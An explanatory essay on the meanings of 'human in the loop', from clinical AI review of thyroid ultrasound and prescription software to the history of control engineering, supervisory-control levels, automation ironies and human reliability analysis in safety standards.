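# What "human in the loop" means in clinical AI and in safety engineering

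## The phrase and the distinctions needed to examine it

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in operating an automated system. Engineers first used the phrase for people who formed part of a control system, such as pilots and gunners. In medicine, it is now the usual assurance that a clinician checks the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The phrase does not specify what the clinician does, when they do it, or whether it changes anything for the patient.

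*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in the medical journal *The BMJ*, presents a case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary needle biopsy and perhaps further unnecessary treatment. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient. If the nodule then turns out to be cancerous, treatment comes late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

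### Four arrangements of one tool

That decision depends partly on the software's place in the clinic's routine. The endocrinologist might scan the patient and record a judgement before seeing the software's output, then revise the judgement if needed. Or the software might measure and grade the nodule and draft a report recommending a biopsy, which the endocrinologist approves. A clinic willing to delegate more could let the software book the biopsy while a member of staff watches the bookings and can cancel one. It could also let the software book biopsies and discharge patients with nobody watching, and have a committee review one record in ten at the end of the month.

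Writers have used "human in the loop" for all four. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) discusses two practices under one human-in-the-loop heading. In one, which it describes as the most common form, radiologists edit an AI draft before it enters the patient's record. In the other, they see the AI output only after their own initial review. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) counts a person who can only stop the machine. *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, from Tech Policy Press, applies the term to review after the event, namely the human intervention that people in Europe can demand once an automated system has decided about them. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) adopts a definition wide enough to cover a monthly audit, since it requires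 only that human input have some operational effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance.

*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) reports a Danish trial of the read-first arrangement. In it, 20 medical students and junior and senior trainee doctors scanned the same five patients, graded each nodule, ran a commercial program called S-Detect, and graded the nodule again. The second grade changed the biopsy recommendation in 11 of 90 analysed cases. Judged against a panel of experts, four of these changes were from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Overall accuracy stayed at about 69 to 70 per cent. Five patients are too few to settle whether the software helps, and ten of the changes came from students and the least experienced doctors. The trial does show that clinicians can abandon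 a correct judgement after seeing the software's output, even when they first reached that judgement independently.

### Control loops and the human's place in them

The loop in the phrase is a control loop, which measures a system's output, compares it with a goal and uses the difference to correct the next action. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when it measures a room at 18, keeps measuring as the room warms, and switches the heating off at 20. Engineers call it feedback when a system's output returns as an input and affects what the system does next.

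If the thermostat is removed and someone who feels the cold turns the valve by hand, that person is a human in the loop in the literal sense. They do the measuring, comparing and correcting, and if they fall asleep, the temperature drifts. Someone who sets the dial on a working thermostat each morning is part of a slower loop around the thermostat's fast one.

By this standard, the endocrinologist who signs a report is only loosely in a loop. The biopsy result may reach the clinician a week later, but the software does not have to receive any feedback and will grade the next nodule exactly as before. The clinical phrase keeps mainly the engineering idea of a step that the process cannot skip.

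The usual terms are defined by that step. A human is *in the loop* when the system does not act or complete its task unless a human acts in each case. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody could intervene in that case. The endocrinologist who grades the nodule or approves the draft is in the loop, and the colleague watching the bookings is on the loop. The monthly audit leaves humans out of the loop for every patient it covers, because those biopsies have already happened.

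Other writers draw these lines differently. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, also reserve "in the loop" for review before use, but they use "on the loop" when software acts first and staff look at selected cases afterwards, which would include the audit. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count overseers as "in the loop" and note that their definition does not require the human to be effective. They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, although they call it misleading.

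Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, ask whether a clinician authorises each action instead of relying on the prepositions. Their scale runs from information (A0) and advice (A1), through actions that software prepares and a clinician confirms (A2), to actions that software takes within set bounds (A3) and management that it adapts over time (A4). Case-by-case authorisation ends between A2 and A3. They grade a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same thyroid software could be A1 in one hospital and A3 in another.

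Authorisation is still not the same as influence, and here Chiodo and colleagues offer a sharper test, taken from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at marked points hands a question to an outside source, the oracle, then receives an answer and carries on. Let the oracle be a human, who may also write a stop symbol that halts the machine with no output. A handover counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and stopping does not count as an output. The number of real queries then sorts the set-ups:

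- With none, the machine computes the same function whoever sits beside it, and the human can only prevent the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring.
- With exactly one, whose answer is the output, the human finishes the work. This is an endpoint action, or in the theory's terms a many-one reduction to the human.
- With more than one, and possibly no limit fixed in advance, the work passes back and forth. This is involved interaction, a Turing reduction.

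An endocrinologist who can only accept or reject the draft report is a trivial monitor by this test, even though no biopsy takes place without their signature. If the endocrinologist can rewrite the grade, the signature is an endpoint action.

### The machine-learning sense

Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for human work done during training, before a system is used on patients. People label the images a model learns from. In active learning, the algorithm selects the cases for which an expert's label would be most useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and developers turn those judgements into a reward signal for further training. Lazaros and colleagues include all of this in human-in-the-loop AI, along with oversight of systems in use.

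In this sense, a radiologist who outlined nodules for the software's developer five years ago is in the loop, despite having no part in the decision about today's patient. The training sense is closer to the thermostat, since the human's correction alters what the model does next. At the point of care, rejecting an output changes one patient's report but not the model, unless someone feeds the correction back. Some proposals do both. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management*, a review of software that outlines the aorta on scans, describes the human in the loop as a physician who verifies the outline, corrects it and stays responsible for the decision, and whose corrections can also refine the model. Training the model and checking its outputs need separate evidence, because good labels may produce a better model without making anyone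 better at catching its remaining mistakes.

### When the check happens, and how it can fail

In prior review, a human accepts, edits or rejects an output before it takes effect. In retrospective review, a human checks outputs, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. If an output wrongly recommends a biopsy, only prior review can spare that patient the procedure, though retrospective review can protect later patients if someone acts on the findings.

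The same product may move from one kind of review to the other, so a statement that it has a human in the loop needs a date. Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an article from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), describes a plan in which physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 retrospectively. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that there were still "doctors in the loop" while the AI was "still doing all the work". In the next phase, 10 per cent of cases are checked. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a second Utah pilot, for new acne prescriptions, also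 loosens physician review in three stages.

Even prior review fails if the reviewer defers to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, either by following a wrong one or by missing something the system did not flag. With the thyroid software, the endocrinologist might biopsy a harmless cyst because of a red warning, or pass over a cancer because no warning appeared. Clinicians also err in the other direction. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review, pairs automation bias with algorithmic aversion, the undue rejection of AI recommendations.

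This makes approval rates hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a clinician who changes little may be reviewing accurate drafts or may not be looking closely. The human is also not always the better judge. The same paper cites a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the AI's disagreements with human reviewers.

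### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Whether a human is in the loop depends on where the boundary of the task is drawn. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. No human has been in the loop for moving the car to a requested floor since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The Danish thyroid trial shows why the boundary matters. The participants who checked S-Detect's output had also helped to produce it by choosing the images it analysed, and the program's accuracy on the same patients ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between participants.

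Programs differ in what they show the human. The thyroid program S-Detect displays measurements and a description of the nodule along with its result. Another, ITS100, shows a probability of malignancy coloured red or green. A clinician can compare a description of a nodule's margins with the image, but a percentage alone gives them much less to check.

**What can the human change?** *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared two rules for using the AI system ITS100 on stored scans of 389 thyroid nodules. Groups of senior and junior sonographers first agreed on a risk category without seeing the AI result. Under the mandatory rule, the AI result then moved that category up or down by one level. Under the flexible rule, the group saw the AI result and decided whether to change the category. Only the flexible rule clearly improved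 the senior group's accuracy, and only the mandatory rule clearly improved the junior group's. The study used group verdicts from one hospital, and 58 per cent of the nodules were malignant, far more than in ordinary practice. Still, it suggests that giving the human more discretion is not always safer.

**How much time does the human have?** Participants in the Danish trial had ten minutes per patient. Hartsock and colleagues cite a study in which AI drafts cut radiologists' average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds without an increase in clinically significant errors. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but unable to do anything.

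**What happens if the human does nothing?** People get busy, and the default then decides the outcome.

For the thyroid software the answers come out roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Which loop | What the human sees | What the human can change | Time | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads first | One patient's examination | The patient and images, then the output | The final grade | The appointment | No grade, no biopsy |
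| Clinician approves a draft | One patient's report | The draft, and the images if opened | The draft, or only whether it goes out | Often a few minutes or less | The report waits |
| Software books, staff monitor | The stream of bookings | A list, perhaps with alerts | Whether a booking stands | Until the biopsy | The biopsy goes ahead |
| Software books, committee audits | The software's record over a month | A sample of past cases | How the clinic uses the software in future | None for the patients sampled | The software carries on as before |

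### Three jobs for the human

A more basic question is what the human is for. One possible job is to be a working part of the system, contributing something the task needs. The sonographer who holds the probe does this, and so does a physician in an example from Crootof and colleagues. The software's estimate of a treatment's risk assumes that transfusion is available, but the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse blood.

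The human may instead be a safety measure, there to catch errors. To judge how well that works, we need to know what share of the errors the person catches. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an automated system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those with human review. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect exactly. But even if the reviewers account for the whole gap, too many errors remained for their review to be an acceptable safeguard.

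The remaining job is to bear responsibility, so that patients, courts and employers know who answers for the decision. This requires only a named person and a rule that makes them responsible. The person doesn't have to affect the output, so an endocrinologist who signs every draft unread can hold this job while adding nothing to the system's safety.

One person can do all three jobs, as the physician who corrects the outline of an artery is meant to. The jobs can also conflict. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to notice and correct problems, but they argue that it also makes the combined process less predictable. They also see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how such systems reach a result and assigning responsibility for it.

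Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine more specific roles for the human and complain that policymakers rarely specify which they want. Correcting errors, taking over when a machine breaks down and slowing a process down mostly belong with safety. Accountability belongs with responsibility, as does giving reasons for a decision, though more loosely. Linking the system to its users is work that the system needs done. Two roles, protecting the dignity of the person affected and preserving human jobs, fit none of these three categories.

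## The human operator in control engineering, 1940s to 1990s

Control engineers first studied the human as a working part of a machine. In the Second World War, a gunner aimed a power-driven gun by watching a moving target and turning a handle that controlled the motor. If the gunner stopped, the gun stopped following the target. Designers could calculate how the motor would respond to the handle, but not how the gunner would respond to the target.

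Some aircraft researchers doubted that anyone could write a mathematical model of a pilot. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, quotes a British report of 1930 that made two objections. A pilot who followed certain control laws in one aircraft would change them in the next, perhaps without noticing, and there were too many possible laws to analyse. By the early 1940s, however, engineers had a mature theory of feedback and were building weapons that needed human operators.

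### The gunner as part of a servo

In 1942, Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, gave a lecture to the Servo Panel on the firm's methods of designing gun controls, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution*. The panel was a government committee through which engineers shared wartime work on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to bring something to a commanded position.

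Tustin recorded how operators moved the handle, and how far off their aim was, while they followed a simulated moving target. He hoped to find a rule simple enough to go into the equations that engineers already used for automatic systems. No simple rule fitted exactly, but one came close enough to be useful:

handle speed now ≈ a × (error a moment ago) + b × (rate of change of that error)

A person needs time to see an error and move the handle. Tustin found that this delay limits how accurately anyone can follow a target, however good the rest of the equipment is. He also found that a linear rule did not fully explain the operator's handle movements, which were jerky and partly haphazard. Engineers call the unexplained part the remnant. Tustin's division of behaviour into a linear rule and a remnant became the standard way to model a human operator.

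Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, took more interest in the jerks. *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies* (Gaines, 1965) summarises his proposal that an operator's output is a series of separate "ballistic" movements, which the operator cannot correct until they are over, even when the target moves smoothly. Later evidence supports something similar. *Visuo‐manual tracking* (Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people following a target repeatedly stopped responding to what they saw, for 200 to 500 milliseconds at a time. Some of what engineers had put down to random noise may therefore come from gaps in the operator's attention to new information.

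American designers concluded from this kind of variability that the operator's task should be made simpler. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler. The machinery should therefore do the difficult parts, so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier", which makes a signal larger and contributes no judgement. In this design philosophy the human was in the loop, but the engineer aimed to leave them as little to do as possible.

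### The pilot as an equation

By 1967 the phrase was the title of a volume, Smith's "Man in the Loop", in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a 16-volume series that General Dynamics prepared for NASA. Smith (1967) begins with early aircraft, in which the pilot chose the course and kept the machine steady. Without the pilot's corrections, the system was unstable, so a small disturbance would grow. By 1967 autopilots kept aircraft steady, and the pilot's main role had changed from "a stabilizing element to that of a systems manager". Missiles, by contrast, began without people, and engineers were now removing some of the automation so that astronauts could take part.

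Smith considered how much the human should take part to be one of the hardest questions in designing such a system, and designers had not always answered it by analysis. Often the pilot was aboard for another reason, such as landing the vehicle, and by convention took command of whatever else the vehicle did.

To include a pilot in the calculations, engineers wrote a transfer function. It describes what a component does to signals of different frequencies: how much it enlarges or shrinks each one, and how much it shifts it in time. Smith gives this form for a human who watches an error on a display and tries to remove it:

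H = K · e^(−τs) · (1 + Ls) / [(1 + Gs)(1 + Ns)]

Here s stands for frequency in the mathematical form control engineers use. Multiplying a signal by s gives its rate of change, and dividing by s accumulates it over time. The other letters describe the person.

| Term | What it represents | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| K, gain | How strongly the operator responds to an error of a given size | 1 to 100 |
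| τ, reaction delay | Time for senses, nerves and brain to process the error | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |
| L, lead | How far the operator responds to the error's rate of change | 0 to 2.5 seconds |
| G, lag | How far the operator smooths the error over time | 0 to 20 seconds |
| N, muscle lag | Sluggishness of nerves and muscles in carrying out the movement | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds |

The ranges are wide because the operator adapts to the machine, adjusting gain, lead and lag without conscious effort. But the reaction delay hardly changes with the task. The equation has narrow limits because researchers fitted it to small groups of trained, motivated people who were tracking steadily. Smith warns that it cannot predict the response to a sudden jump.

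It also covers only what Smith calls compensatory control, in which the operator reacts to the error alone. An operator who can see where the target is heading may act before any error exists. In an emergency, a trained pilot may follow a prepared sequence of actions. If the airspeed drops too far, for example, the pilot adds power and dives, even when the aircraft is already low, and corrects the altitude afterwards.

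### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel's *The Man-Machine System Concept* (1962) defined its subject as a closed loop containing a machine and "an actively participating human operator". Their 1974 review describes experiments showing how such an operator adapts. A professional instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and pressed on a stiff stick to keep the error at zero, while an analogue computer simulated different vehicles. The stick set the speed of movement with one vehicle and the acceleration with another. A relatively untrained non-pilot did the remaining test in the table below, in which the stick set position directly. C stands for the strength of the vehicle's response.

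| What the stick sets | Vehicle | What the operator did | Operator (without delay) | Delay | Operator × vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | C | Accumulated the error over time | K/s | 0.18 s | KC/s |
| Speed | C/s | Copied the error, scaled | K | 0.14 s | KC/s |
| Acceleration | C/s² | Responded to the error's rate of change | Ks | 0.43 s | KC/s |

The operators behaved quite differently in the three tests, as the report of 1930 had predicted. But each time, operator and vehicle together came out the same. They acted as an integrator, which accumulates its input over time, with a delay. This is the crossover model:

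H × V ≈ (ωc / s) · e^(−τs)

V is the vehicle, and the crossover frequency ωc equals K times C. τ is now an effective delay that also includes muscle lag. Engineers could predict the combined behavior of pilot and aircraft, but not the pilot's behavior alone, because a skilled pilot compensates for whatever the aircraft lacks.

The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a signal comes back the same size after one trip round the loop. The loop strongly corrects errors that change more slowly than this and has little effect on faster ones. A higher crossover frequency therefore means closer tracking, and an operator can raise it by responding more strongly.

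Delay limits how far the operator can go. For a steady wave, the integrator holds the signal back by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. The operator's delay holds it back by a further ωc × τ at the crossover frequency. If the two together reach half a cycle, or π radians, the correction arrives when the error has already reversed. It then pushes the vehicle further off instead of bringing it back. The phase margin is the room left before this happens:

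phase margin = π − π/2 − ωcτ = π/2 − ωcτ

Suppose a pilot tracks with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, about one cycle every two seconds, and an effective delay of 0.3 seconds. Their product is 0.9 radians. Subtracting this from π/2 (about 1.57) leaves a phase margin of 0.67 radians, or 38 degrees, so the loop is stable. If a poor display or tiredness raises the delay to 0.6 seconds, the product rises to 1.8 radians, the margin becomes negative, and each correction makes the next error larger.

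The pilot in the second case is present, alert and trying to help, with full authority over the controls, but those efforts make the aircraft oscillate. To recover, the pilot has to respond less strongly. Lowering the crossover frequency, ωc, from 3 to 2 radians per second leaves a phase margin of about 21 degrees with the same 0.6-second delay, but tracking gets worse. By McRuer and Krendel's rule of thumb, the mean squared error as a share of the target's own movement is one third of (ωi/ωc)², where ωi is the highest frequency in that movement. For a target with frequencies up to 1 radian per second, the lower ωc raises this share from about 4 to about 8 per cent.

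When a vehicle is harder to control, the control loop becomes unstable at a lower crossover frequency. When the stick controlled acceleration, the instructor pilot had to anticipate, and the delay was three times as long as when it controlled speed. By the formula, this lowers the highest stable crossover frequency from about 11 to under 4 radians per second. McRuer and Krendel also list burdens on the operator that a tracking score may not show, such as stress and a reduced capacity to deal with the unexpected.

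These numbers do not apply to a doctor who approves a report, but they show that adding a person to a system does not always make it safer.

### Why a pilot who may take over must already be monitoring

Smith considers two roles for a rocket pilot. In the first, the pilot replaces the automatic controls and steers by hand. Smith judges a pilot's ability to keep a rocket stable about all three axes this way to be "marginal at best", partly because the right way to respond changes during the flight, but says manual control might be adequate in an emergency. In the second, the rocket flies itself and the pilot can interrupt, adjust or command it. Smith calls both arrangements "man in the loop", although the second pilot is on the loop by the definitions used here.

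The second arrangement makes the pilot a backup. Smith notes that a person who takes the controls may need 15 to 30 seconds to find the right gain, lead and lag, a delay that can be catastrophic in an emergency. A pilot who loses control during that period tends to push the controls to their extremes, looking for a familiar pattern to respond to.

A pilot who is going to take over must therefore already be following the loop closely. Smith thought the handover could work if the pilot had been making the control movements in parallel with the automatic system. The pilot would also need extensive displays to work out whether something had failed, and what. A pilot who had to perform as though essential might "as well be made an essential part of the loop". Smith noticed that, oddly, pilots might then take on tasks that automatic systems could have done efficiently.

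A stop button or manual mode gives the operator authority to intervene, but an operator who has not been following events may need more time to use it well than the situation allows.

### Simulation with a human in the loop

Engineers also use "human in the loop" for a kind of test, the human-in-the-loop simulation, in which a person operates an imitation of the system. The phrase then describes how engineers evaluated the design, whether or not the finished product has a human in its loop.

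The practice is at least as old as the wartime gunnery studies. Rolfe's *Two Cambridge Inventors* describes how Craik also worked on flight simulation for the Royal Air Force, when the Link Trainer, a mechanical cockpit, was already accepted for teaching beginners. The method soon spread from single operators to whole organisations. From 1952 to 1954, psychologists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, simulated a radar defence station under attack to study how its crew behaved. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical account, describes how the psychologists had to keep intervening in the system they were trying to observe. Geisler's *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems* (1959) recommended such simulations to the US Air Force for systems it had to specify long before using them.

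Smith describes the procedure for a rocket. Engineers first use the transfer function to represent the pilot, which is cheap. They then replace the transfer function with a trained person in a mock cockpit, where a computer solves the equations of motion and drives the displays. Test pilots fly each phase many times and rate the system from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic). The rating must be 3 or better in normal operation, and 6 or better if the equipment that helps steady the vehicle fails. The engineers change the instruments and controls until the ratings meet these limits.

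Such a test can reveal problems that the equation leaves out, but simulators of the time could not reproduce weightlessness or danger. Smith admitted that the significance of the missing danger was unclear, though results with selected and motivated subjects had been satisfactory. A misplaced sound or movement could also change how the pilot responded. Because cockpits were expensive, engineers tended to reuse old ones, which could make new designs resemble their predecessors.

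### How old the phrase is

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) report that the earliest printed use of "human in the loop" they found is in a 1958 progress report by the Naval Research Laboratory, where Birmingham and Taylor had developed their design philosophy. They found a similar phrase from 1957, about the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of a navigation computer. A 1948 text uses "components in the loop" without mentioning people.

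The phrase was in use by 1958 but may be older. Anderson and Fort searched by hand, mainly in the Internet Archive and also in Google Scholar, so they could have missed an earlier use in a military report or an unscanned typescript. They infer that engineers were probably saying the phrase in the 1940s. This is plausible because in 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, already listed "man out of the loop" among the field's catchphrases.

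Anderson and Fort's survey also shows that the ambiguity dates back to the 1950s, when engineers were already writing about the human both as a component that does part of the work and as a monitor who is there for safety. Birmingham and Taylor distinguished the two roles, and Anderson and Fort conclude that Birmingham and Taylor meant the component. By 1988 "human in the loop" also covered simulations with live participants, and by 1993 it covered people who train an algorithm. The earliest example of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000 and concerns devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, not monitoring. In their survey, the monitoring sense appears in 2011, in work on planning military drone missions.

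### From steering to supervising

As autopilots and computers took over the steering, researchers needed a way to describe the human operator's new role. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called it supervisory control, in which a human sets goals and monitors while a machine does the moment-to-moment control.

Remote control under water made the need for automatic control on the vehicle obvious. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an acoustic command to a vehicle 1,500 metres away takes a second to arrive, and the reply takes another. With a two-second delay, the crossover model gives a stability limit below 0.8 radians per second, even before adding the operator's reaction time. Operators facing such delays usually make a small movement, stop and wait to see the result. Telling the vehicle what to achieve and letting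 it close the fast control loop itself is more practical.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In shortened form they are:

1. The human does all the planning and deciding, and the computer at most carries out the result.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
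3. The computer also suggests one, which the human is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the human enough time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
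9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7. Levels 5 and 6 may look almost the same on a screen, with a proposed action and a button beside it. But if the operator is called away, the action waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Liu and Liu's clinical scale divides at the same point, between A2 and A3.

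The list describes who may decide, but not whether that person is in a condition to do so. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, took up that problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial plants. Designers often automate a process because they regard its operators as unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, and ask them to monitor the automated ones and take over when the automation fails.

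Bainbridge argued that automation undermines people's ability to take over from a machine. Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost that skill by the time the machine fails. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Diagnosing a chemical plant takes longer than Smith's estimate of 15 to 30 seconds, which covered only the adjustment of hand and eye.

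Norman Mackworth had studied vigilance in the Cambridge unit where Craik worked. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society credits that unit with some of the earliest experiments on people and equipment design. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's research to argue that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect some problems for the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

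Checking the computer's decisions is also a problem. If designers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster, the person cannot check each decision by making it again and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at intervening.

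Bainbridge argued from cases and earlier research. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of her argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task under five conditions. In one, they worked alone. In the other four, an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) suggested a route, acted with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or chose without them. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to choose routes by themselves.

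Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked manually. They were also less aware of the situation. They could still report the basic facts on the display, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the task. The intermediate conditions preserved awareness better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through a problem to passively following someone else's solution.

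The experiment was a short laboratory task, so it could not test Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skill over years. But it does distinguish looking at information from understanding it. A supervisor who confirms that an operator had the right screen open has not established that the operator was ready to take over.

### Stages of automation, and objections to ranking it

Sheridan and Verplank's list treats a task as one decision, but a system may automate some parts of the work heavily and others hardly at all. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided work into four stages and allowed each its own level of automation. In air traffic control, for example, a system could:

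- acquire information, by tracking aircraft on radar
- analyse it, by predicting that two aircraft will come too close
- select an action, by recommending that one of them turn
- implement the action, by sending the instruction

A controller who receives only a predicted conflict still has to find a solution. If the system also recommends a turn, the controller is still in the loop but may only have to agree, and so has less reason to work through the problem. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore accepted high automation of the first two stages where the system was reliable, and advised more caution about automating the choice of action when the risks were high.

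Later experiments partly support that distinction. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This drop in performance was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

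Other researchers object to ranking automation at all. One difficulty is that the original list uses a single number for both authority and communication. Levels 2 to 6 mainly concern who decides, whereas levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards. A system might rank low on one and high on the other.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected more broadly that such lists make it look as if designers can move a task from person to machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, automation creates new tasks, such as setting up the machine, working out what it is doing and noticing when its assessment of the situation is wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop debating levels of autonomy, partly because those levels direct attention to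 the computer instead of to how people and computers work together.

The predictions drawn from the levels also need testing outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported on licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. Professional crews have training, procedures and colleagues that a student in a short experiment lacks, and these may matter more than the level of automation.

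## Human intervention as a safety measure in engineering standards, 1970s to 2026

When engineers decide how far to rely on the operators of a hazardous plant, they ask the same questions about an operator's action as about a relief valve: which hazard it prevents, what triggers it, how long it takes, how often it fails, and whether the fault that causes the hazard could also disable the safeguard. If the action meets their conditions, they give it a numerical value in the safety calculation. Otherwise they leave it out, even if an operator is in the control room all day.

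### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that someone will fail at a defined task. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories in the US in the 1960s. A US government study of reactor accidents applied it to nuclear power in 1975. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator.

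The analyst splits a task into steps and gives each one a basic error probability. The analyst then adjusts these for conditions such as stress or a confusing control panel, draws a tree of the possible successes and failures, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in failure. Suppose an operator misses an alarm 1 time in 100 and, after noticing it, turns the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000. The response then fails about 13 times in 1,000.

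A second operator may help less than expected. If two operators each miss the alarm 1 time in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. But both may be tired from the same night shift, or each may assume that the other is dealing with the alarm. THERP calls this dependence and sorts it into five levels. In the table, p is the second operator's usual probability of failure, here 0.01.

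| Dependence | Second operator's probability of failure once the first has failed | With p = 0.01 | Both fail, per 10,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.51 | About 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Under high dependence, the second operator fails at least half the time after the first has failed, however small p is. Training the second operator to be more careful therefore achieves little. Separating the two operators helps more, for instance by giving them different information or having them work at different times.

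The fractions in these formulas have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts kept using them unchanged. In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst first looks for a relationship that could make the two failures dependent. If there is one, the analyst either makes a quick estimate or works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second.

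The final version of the THERP handbook, from 1983, also estimates how often a checker misses someone else's error. It gives 1 time in 10 for a routine check with a written list, 1 in 5 without a list, and 1 in 100 when the checker takes an active part, such as making a measurement. These are rough estimates for nuclear plants and do not transfer directly to a clinic, but they suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on what the checker has to do.

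### The operator as part of a safety system

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when a hazard arises. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electronics or software. Its first parts appeared in 1998 and its second edition in 2010. IEC 61511, whose second edition appeared in 2016, applies the same approach to process industries such as chemicals and oil.

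Both standards rate safeguards that act only occasionally by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that they fail when needed. They group safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and each further level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter.

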